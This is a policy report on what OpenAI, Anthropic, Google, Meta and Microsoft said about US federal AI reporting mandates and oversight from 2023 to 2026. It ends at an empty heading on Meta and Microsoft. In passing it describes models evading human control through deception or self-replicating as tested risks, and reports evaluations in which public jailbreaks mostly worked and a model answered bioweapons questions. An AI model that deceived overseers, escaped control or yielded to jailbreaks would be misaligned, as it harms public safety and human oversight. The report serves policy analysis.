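# What frontier AI companies have said about federal reporting mandates and oversight, 2023 to 2026

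## What the companies asked for and promised in 2023

Frontier AI companies build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time (frontier models). Since 2023 the US government has tried several ways of finding out what these companies are building and how dangerous it might be, and the companies have often said which ways they would accept. Five companies dominate the debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google develops its models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that outsiders can download and run themselves. Microsoft builds some models of its own, but in 2023 its main role was as OpenAI's investor and the operator of the data centers where OpenAI trained its models.

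### Promises, mandates and the law behind them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The company decides what to disclose and when, and it can stop. A reporting mandate legally requires a company to give the government specified information, so officials can demand the information and punish a refusal. A mandate need not restrict what the company does. For example, a company might have to report that it is training a large model but remain free to train it. A licensing requirement goes further, because the company needs permission first.

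A president who wants to impose a mandate without waiting for Congress must base it on an existing statute. President Biden based the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law. The DPA lets the president direct industry for national defense, such as by requiring a manufacturer to fill government orders before those of other customers. It also lets the president collect information from companies about the industrial capacity that defense depends on, and a company that willfully refuses can face prosecution.

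After that order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test models for dangerous abilities and write guidance on testing. The institute initially had no regulatory powers. It had access to a model before release only if the developer agreed, and it could not block the release. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A company that "supports federal regulation" could therefore be supporting a rule that adds oversight or one that mostly removes stricter state rules. In 2025, for example, Google asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" on frontier AI.

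### Requests in the spring of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He suggested a new government agency to license AI, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a check on whether they can copy themselves, according to the transcript in Hygo News' *Samuel Altman CEO OpenAI ChatGPT on AI regulations Senate hearing*. He added that he "would require independent audits" by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

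OpenAI was more guarded in writing. In April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had asked for advice on holding AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on June 12, supported "registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. OpenAI said a duty to disclose training runs "could be appropriate to consider". Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security, and the government might license computing providers too. Altman had used the word "require" about audits, but the comment said they "may be increasingly valuable" and listed open questions about who would choose the assessors and what standard they would apply. OpenAI also saw a role for voluntary commitments before new laws took full effect,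 and companies made such commitments about six weeks later.

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call within days and added much more detail. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), dated May 25, proposed a new agency to license both highly capable models and the data centers that run them. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it before release. Monitoring would continue after release. To decide which models the law should cover, Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold (an amount of computation above which a rule applies) and soon moving to one based on what models can do. Data center operators might report any customer whose usage looked like a large training run.

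Microsoft's stated reason for licensing was that society should not leave such matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone". Microsoft already owned large data centers, so one might suspect it of favoring a license that smaller rivals would struggle to get. It answered that developers could build their own infrastructure and qualify, but this does not fully resolve the concern. Microsoft still supported licensing after signing the July promises. Its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published that September, backed the licensing regime in a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley.

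Anthropic's request came closest to a reporting mandate in the strict sense. In Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), its June filing to the NTIA, the company recommended that developers register large training runs with their home government before starting them. The register would be confidential. Entries could cover:

- the model's size and type, and the total computation
- the intended completion date
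- the safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring and halting the run
- the responsible team members

Anthropic called 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training, a "plausible bar for now." The executive order adopted the same number in October 2023. Anthropic wanted evaluations of dangerous capabilities to eventually replace computation as the measure.

The filing also recommended that government require companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public, and that it mandate external red-teaming before release. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. Anthropic's main recommendations did not include a license, but they did include a risk threshold above which a developer with inadequate safeguards would halt deployment and notify regulators, which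 might work much like a license in practice. Anthropic's public summary, *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, is worded slightly more softly, using "Establish" where the filing has "Require pre-registration".

Google accepted legal duties but wanted them to depend on how a system was used, whereas OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic wanted duties that applied to a powerful model before anyone had put it to use. Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2023, proposed that existing regulators in fields such as health and finance apply and update their own rules. Systems for high-risk uses would need documentation and a risk assessment by independent experts, who could be the company's own staff. Their developers would disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets, and would face proportionate penalties for breaking the rules.

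In its June filing to the NTIA, which Newsio quotes, Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI". Under that approach, a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise the sector regulators. Google also told the NTIA that audits could give assurance but were hard to carry out well, according to Search Engine Journal. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* described the companies as agreeing that regulation was important but divided over which agency should do it. But they also disagreed about whether the government should be told about a model while it was still in training.

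No equivalent filing from Meta has been found. Search Engine Journal covered only the other four companies' filings, and the White House had invited the chief executives of those four companies, but not Meta's, to a meeting in May. The NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 comments, so a filing from Meta could have been missed. Meta's view on federal reporting in the spring of 2023 is unknown.

### The eight commitments of July 2023

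On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Promise | Who would receive information | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and externally | The public, through company reports | Read the reports; no outside body confirms them |
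| 2. Work toward sharing information on risks | Other companies in a forum; governments "as appropriate" | See who joins a forum, but not what members share |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | No one | No means provided |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | The company | Look for a bounty program or contest |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and visual content | Users | Test the content with the company's tools |
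| 6. Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | The public | Read the reports |
| 7. Prioritize research on societal risks | No specified recipient | Look for published research |
| 8. Build AI for society's greatest challenges and support education about it | No specified recipient | No measure of success |

The red-teaming promise was the most specific. Companies would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. They would draw on independent experts, but each company would choose its own. The text did not specify any test result that would require a company to hold back a model, although Altman had told the Senate that a model should have to pass tests.

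The promise to share information with government was much weaker. Its only firm commitment was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. Governments appear only at the end, as one of several groups with which companies would "engage closely". The text names no agency to receive information, does not specify what companies must share and sets no deadline. A company could have kept this promise by joining an industry association. The promise required much less than the register Anthropic had proposed the month before or the advance notice in Microsoft's paper. The July text left out both ideas, as well as licensing.

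The companies promised more on public reports. They said they would publish a report on each significant new release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Each company could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that it judged irresponsible to disclose. The promise applied only to public releases, so companies did not have to report on models they kept for internal use.

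### The limit on scope

Five of the eight commitments referred to particular models, and these covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They were the commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, content marking and public reports. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the current frontier, so these five commitments applied to no model on the market when the companies signed. The White House's fact sheet for the press, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), made the commitments seem broader by describing testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release" without mentioning the limit.

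The wording also favored companies slightly behind the leaders. The list of models that a new model had to surpass included none of Meta's, and under a literal reading, Meta could have kept releasing new models less capable than GPT-4 without ever having to red-team them or report on them. In September 2023, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the test to compare a new model with the same company's most advanced one.

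### The missing auditor, and the reply

The White House appointed no auditor for the voluntary commitments, and their text set no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a design flaw because nobody created a way to monitor the companies' public promises or report their progress to the public.

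The administration's document setting out the voluntary commitments calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described them as steps to take while the administration worked on regulation. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT similarly wrote that binding rules would take time and that the promises gave "some measure of accountability" meanwhile. In the think tank CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), CNAS's Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step that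 had to lead to binding regulation.

This is a fair defense of a stopgap, but it depends on the law being passed. The commitments had no end date and no fallback if the law didn't pass. They formally remained in place after the executive order ended, although Anthropic removed them from its website in 2025.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They counted only what a company had published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

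| Company | Score | Indicators met, of 30 | Credit for sharing information with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 | No |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 22 | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 | No |

These five did comparatively well, since the average across all 16 companies was 53%. But a lost point means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to publish any. This matters most for model weight security, because a careful company might well keep its defenses secret. Meta scored zero in that category, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 66.7%.

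All 16 companies earned credit for joining an information-sharing forum simply because they belonged to AISI's consortium, a group of outside organizations working with the institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the government, because they had agreements that let AISI test their models directly. These agreements are the clearest case of a company keeping the second promise, and they were made with an institute that the government created after the two companies had signed the commitments.

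Only the same two companies showed red-teaming across all the risk areas in the first commitment. Every company publicly reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

The companies' own accounts were more favorable. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* reported "significant progress". A year after the signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found real work on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

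## The 2023 reporting order and the companies' response to the proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the companies made their voluntary commitments. Most of the order applied only to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to legally require developers of the most powerful models to report what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

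### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. It defined this as a model that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), works across many kinds of task, and performs very well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards before release.

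Developers would have to report on:

- current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

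The order directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report.

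Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission to train or release anything. It was far weaker than the licensing that OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for that spring. It was closer to the register of training runs that Anthropic had proposed in June, although Anthropic had also wanted the government to mandate external red-teaming.

The order set thresholds that would apply until the department chose its own. The reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

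The legal basis was the president's power under the DPA to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The DPA is a law about industrial capacity, so its connection to AI safety reports is not obvious. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys industries important to defense, explained the connection in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). BIS argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cyber defenses already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government must therefore know who is developing these models, whether they are reliable enough for settings where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. BIS said the government also needs red-team results to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models to make weapons.

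This argument is strongest for reporting on supply and weaker for reporting red-team results, because a model's ability to help a terrorist is little evidence of what American industry can produce.

### The companies' reactions in autumn 2023

None of the known statements from the five companies that autumn takes a position on the reporting duty itself. Microsoft's was the most favorable. The White House (2023) list of reactions, published the day after the signing, quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, calling the order "another critical step forward". Smith said it built on the July commitments.

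Kent Walker, the top lawyer at Google's parent company Alphabet, said Google was reviewing the order and was confident that the company's existing practices would "align with its principles". In the fuller version in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, Walker also said he looked forward to working constructively with agencies. This committed Google to very little, because a company can agree with an order's principles and still object to a particular reporting requirement.

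In *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, Jones (2023) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who thanked the administration for its leadership and its work to bring the benefits of AI to all Americans. The statement did not address reporting.

Anthropic wrote the most about the order but did not mention the reporting duty, which is a little surprising because the order had just adopted something like Anthropic's own proposal. *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), dated November 5, welcomed the new work for NIST and a pilot program to give academic researchers access to data and computing power. The post also said that Anthropic's internal safety policy could serve as a prototype for regulation but "not as an alternative to regulation".

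No statement from Meta on the order has been found. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, spoke in London that week ahead of a British summit on AI safety. He warned against premature calls for regulation and likened fears about AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). His remarks suggest skepticism about regulation in general, but they were not about the order.

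### The rule that BIS proposed

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. On September 11 it proposed a rule that would turn this one-time survey into regular reports, and it took public comments until October 11 under the regulation identifier number (RIN) 0694-AJ55.

The proposed rule kept the order's main thresholds of more than 10^26 operations for a training run and more than 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. BIS left the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

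The reporting process had several steps:

1. Every quarter, a company over a threshold would email BIS a notice of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions on the topics in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix them. If they were unclear, it would have seven days to clarify, with extensions on request.
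4. A company whose large projects had ended would confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

The duty covered individuals, universities and the foreign branches of US companies, but BIS expected few of them to reach the thresholds. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies reached them at the time, all well-resourced technology companies, and it named none. It also said the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

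The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that a company that failed to report could face a demand for the information, criminal prosecution or both. The DPA sets the maximum penalty for a willful refusal at a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Any company that could afford a cluster of this size could easily pay the fine, so the threat of prosecution mattered much more.

### How long a reportable training run takes

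A cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision, so such a cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters never reach their theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

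That is less than a third of a quarter, and slightly less than the 30 days a company would have to answer questions. BIS could therefore learn about a run before it finished only if the company announced it in advance, which is why the six-month forecast mattered. A company that decided on April 20 to start a run immediately would have sent its last notice on April 15 and would not owe another until July 15, when the model could be about two months old. In explaining the rule, BIS said that reports would also cover the quarter just ended, so it would eventually learn of the run.

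MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, addressed this problem in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It suggested extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened, and a reporting schedule tied to the typical length of large training runs.

### Whether the five companies commented

No comment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft on the proposed rule has been found. Any of them may still have filed one, and the absence of a comment would not show whether a company supported the rule.

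Microsoft did file on other parts of the order. In February 2024, Microsoft (2024) answered NIST's questions about the agency's assignments under the order, which included the red-teaming guidance that would shape what companies reported. It warned that the field lacked widely recognized ways to prove that a test of an AI system measures what it should. It called the evaluation of models' emergent abilities "currently anecdotal" and advised people to rely on test results only as far as the science justified. The warning implies that officials could receive a full set of red-team results and still not know how dangerous a model was, though Microsoft was not arguing against reporting.

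The other filing concerned a separate Commerce Department rule that would require cloud providers to collect information about their foreign customers. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft asked the department in April to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". In 2023 Microsoft had suggested that data center operators might report customers who appeared to be training large models. The two positions are compatible, since checking a few very large customers is much less work than collecting data on every foreign one. But they show that a company can endorse a duty in principle and object to the details once an agency writes them down, so we can't reliably infer what the companies thought of the BIS rule from their general statements in 2023.

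### What the trade associations asked for

Three associations with large technology companies among their members did comment: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the US Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Google and Meta belonged to CCIA in 2024. The Chamber does not publish a full list of its members, and no 2024 list has been found that shows which of the five companies belonged to SIIA. FedScoop described the Chamber, SIIA and another group, NetChoice, as representing some of the largest AI and technology companies in the world.

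Members of a trade association do not necessarily share its views. In October 2023 NetChoice attacked the order as an "AI red tape wish list", but Axios (2023) noted that Google and Meta, both NetChoice members, also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) submitted the most detailed of the three comments. It said it supported BIS's efforts and asked for changes to the process.

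| Issue | BIS proposal | CCIA request |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reports | Every quarter | Once or twice a year |
| Time to answer questions | 30 days | 60 days |
| How to send information | Notices by email | A more secure method, with published security protocols |
| Confidentiality | DPA limits on disclosure | Also an explicit exemption from public records requests |
| What counts as training | Any process by which a model learns from data | A list of activities that companies need not report |
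| The questions | BIS writes them | BIS develops them in open consultation |

CCIA argued that quarterly reports would overburden the companies and BIS. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all respondents, which CCIA divided among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. CCIA said the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no estimate of its own. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need about two full-time employees, a small cost next to a cluster worth billions of dollars.

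The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also recommended annual reports, saying that BIS had not justified quarterly ones. About a dozen 29-day training runs fit into a year, and if companies still had to forecast only six months ahead, they would never have to give advance notice of runs planned for the other half of the year. A longer forecast would have fixed this, although plans made a year ahead are less reliable.

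The associations had a better case on security. SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked BIS to limit collection strictly to what it needs and pointed to the risks of sending the information by email. Together, the reports would show where the largest clusters were, how each company guarded its model weights and what dangerous capabilities its models had, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

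Some requests would have narrowed the rule's scope, such as CCIA's list of exempt activities and a think tank's request that BIS adjust the requirements for open-source models (Center for Data Innovation, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, 2024). Meta, which released its main models for anyone to download, might have benefited from the open-source adjustment, but there is no evidence that it asked for one.

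### Commenters who wanted more reporting

Several nonprofits supported the rule, and some wanted it to go further. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) said the rule would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and clusters. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so it knows from experience how much outsiders depend on developers for information.

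The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, called the rule a promising first step. It also wanted broader quarterly reports, a registry of AI chips, and a confidential channel for workers to contact the government. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the AI policy think tank IAPS similarly recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report.

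These proposals dealt with a weakness that more frequent reports would not fix, which was that BIS would mostly know what the companies chose to write down. The DPA allows inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposed rule did not make either routine. An employee who knew that a report left out a worrying test result could have told BIS, if there had been a safe way to do so.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. A statute would have addressed doubts about whether the DPA covered the reporting requirement. It would also have kept a new president from ending the requirement by revoking the executive order.

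### Voluntary testing by the government

Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had meanwhile agreed to give the government access to their models, which the BIS rule would not have provided. AISI announced the agreements on August 29, 2024. It would receive major new models before and after their public release, conduct joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Altman welcomed the agreement and said it was important for this kind of testing to happen "at the national level". California's legislature had just passed a safety bill for frontier models, which OpenAI opposed.

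The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. In the Claude evaluation, AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and found that most worked. Under the BIS rule, the government would have learned this only if Anthropic had run a similar test and reported the result.

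The agreements, however, covered only companies that volunteered. Google, Meta and Microsoft had no equivalent agreement at the time. The BIS rule would have applied to any US company above a threshold, including one that did not want government involvement.

### Anthropic's case for targeted regulation

On October 31, 2024, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, a broader argument for binding rules. It urged governments to act within 18 months because models were improving fast. For example, the best score on a test of real-world programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year.

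Anthropic wanted a law requiring each frontier developer to publish a safety policy like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Developers would also publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and the government would need a way to verify their statements. Regulators could give companies incentives to write good policies without dictating every detail. Anthropic stressed that the rules should be simple and narrow to avoid needless burdens. It preferred a federal law but thought state laws might be needed if Congress was too slow.

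In June 2023, Anthropic had proposed a confidential register of training runs. By late 2024, it emphasized public disclosure, which would let researchers, journalists and competitors check the information as well as officials. The BIS rule was closer to the 2023 proposal, because the DPA generally forbids the government to publish what it collects. The two approaches could work together, with technical secrets going to the government and safety policies to the public. Anthropic's essay is therefore good evidence that it supported mandatory disclosure in late 2024, but it does not show whether Anthropic liked the BIS rule.

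### What the government collected

BIS never put the quarterly system into effect. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no final version has been found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* confirms the revocation date. The mandatory survey of January 2024 is the only collection under section 4.2 that BIS described. BIS said it had gathered information covering the order's requirements, but it did not publish the answers or name the companies that responded.

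## After the order's repeal: the companies' 2025 advice to the White House

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term, ending the plan for frontier companies to send the government regular reports on their training runs and safety tests.

### What the repeal ended and what it left in place

The repeal did not close AISI, because the Commerce Department had set up the institute itself. AISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, and in March Anthropic asked the new administration to preserve the institute and build on those agreements. That month, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described the institute as "currently being gutted". The DPA remained law, so a later president could use it to demand the same reports.

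The commitments the companies made in July 2023 did not depend on the order, but its repeal made the regulations meant to replace them less likely. In March 2025, the press reported that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. This is unconfirmed, and removing a web page would not in itself withdraw a commitment.

The administration explained the repeal in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), saying the old order had imposed "burdensome government requirements restricting private sector AI development and deployment". This poorly describes section 4.2, which required reports but imposed no restrictions.

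The companies' views on the repeal itself are harder to establish. Google came closest to welcoming it. In March it told the White House that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long and that this was starting to change under the new administration. But Google was describing a general change of direction and did not mention the order. Anthropic did not mention the order in its submission, and neither did OpenAI in its proposals on regulation. None of the three asked the administration to restore the reporting duty.

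### The request for advice

On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited the public to submit suggestions for the plan, of up to 15 pages, by March 15. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, later published 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to* the request.

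OSTP listed risks, regulation and safety standards among the possible topics, but it said the plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. In February, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". A company that wanted mandatory reports therefore had good reason to word the request carefully or leave it out. The submissions are better evidence of what each company thought worth requesting from this administration than of everything it would have accepted.

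Anthropic filed its submission on March 6, and OpenAI and Google filed theirs on March 13. All three companies published them. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had not publicized its submission by March 17, though Meta gave a copy to Platformer. Microsoft's submission is known from a summary that Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described and from PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, which also covered Meta's submission.

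| Company | Should testing or reporting be required? | Who should be in charge? | What should companies get? | Should federal law preempt state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed voluntary cooperation only | Commerce Department, perhaps through a remodeled AISI | Liability protection, threat intelligence, easier contracts | Yes, on frontier model security, for participants |
| Anthropic | Testing, if evidence shows critical national security risks | AISI and NIST | Threat intelligence and faster security clearances, but not as part of a trade | No position |
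| Google | Proposed voluntary evaluations; opposed broad mandatory disclosure | Commerce Department and NIST | Acceptance of US tests abroad; no liability for users' misuse | Yes, on frontier models |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | A declaration that training on public data is fair use | Warned about fragmented state rules; exact request unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Supported NIST, in an unknown role | Help with energy, data and skills | Unknown |

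### OpenAI: access in exchange for relief

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's submission, which proposed a partnership that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" to the federal government, possibly by "reimagining" AISI. Participating companies would keep officials informed about their models' risks and abilities, and agencies would set up secure sites for testing the models.

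In return, participants would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and strong protection for any information they shared. They would also get liability protection, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

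This trade looks lopsided. The state rules would have bound companies, but OpenAI didn't specify a minimum amount of information for participants to share, a test for them to pass or a penalty for pulling out. In principle, a company could have joined, shared very little and kept the exemption. But the rewards might have attracted companies that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not yet agreed to government testing.

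Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* inferred from OpenAI's repeated emphasis on the word "voluntary" that the company did not want mandatory testing, evaluations or safety standards. OpenAI never said so outright, and Lehane's introduction even described developers' freedom as given "in exchange for following clear, common-sense technical standards", with accountability for those who do not follow them. But the detailed proposals included no way to enforce the standards, so Transformer's reading seems right.

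OpenAI's main argument for preemption was competition with China. It cited 781 state AI bills proposed that year and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden would fall on the American companies. The difference in enforcement is real, but the same argument also counts against federal duties on American developers, including the licensing OpenAI had supported in 2023.

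### Anthropic: a duty that waits for evidence

Anthropic (2025) was the only one of the three companies with published submissions to say when the government should require testing. If there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, it wrote, developers "should be required" to test for them. But the government first needed the ability to produce and judge that evidence. Anthropic therefore asked the administration to:

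- preserve AISI and build on its agreements with companies
- have NIST develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and AI developers
- give evaluators access to classified computing systems
- hire people who understood both national security and AI

Anthropic thought the evidence was already starting to appear. Its own tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic was worried about a more capable successor that would answer such questions just as readily, though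 it did not think R1 itself was dangerous.

The proposal's main weakness is that officials can test any model once it is public, but before release they depend on developers to volunteer. A company that never volunteered could release a dangerous model before anyone had the evidence needed to require tests of it. Anthropic also did not define a "critical" risk or suggest who would decide whether the condition had been met. Its reasoning makes more sense politically, because an administration that had just scrapped one mandate was unlikely to adopt another but might fund a testing team.

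Anthropic asked the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they developed, tested and secured their models, and to move them toward a common standard of disclosure. The one form of pressure it proposed was using purchasing rules to reward better security among the government's AI suppliers. It did not address preemption of state AI laws.

### Google: evaluations yes, broad disclosure no

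In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025), Google wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where the government had special expertise, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST could lead by creating voluntary evaluations, writing guidelines on security and responsible scaling, and helping a private evaluation industry grow. It also said that Congress should preempt state laws on frontier models, a subject it considered "properly a federal prerogative".

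Google proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. An American developer would work with the US government on a narrow set of rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate even if no law required it. But foreign governments would have to trust the American tests, and they might be reluctant to if the tests were voluntary.

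Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would give away trade secrets, let competitors copy a product or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. It preferred the existing practice of publishing technical reports and model cards, short documents that describe what a model does and where it falls short. Google did not discuss confidential reporting to an agency, which BIS had proposed. Its objections are reasonable for detailed public reports but much weaker for confidential ones, because competitors and attackers would see those only if they leaked.

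It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers or users misuse a model, because a developer can often see little of how others use it. That is true of a model that customers run on their own machines, but the argument is less convincing when people use the model through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for abuse.

### Meta and Microsoft: partial accounts

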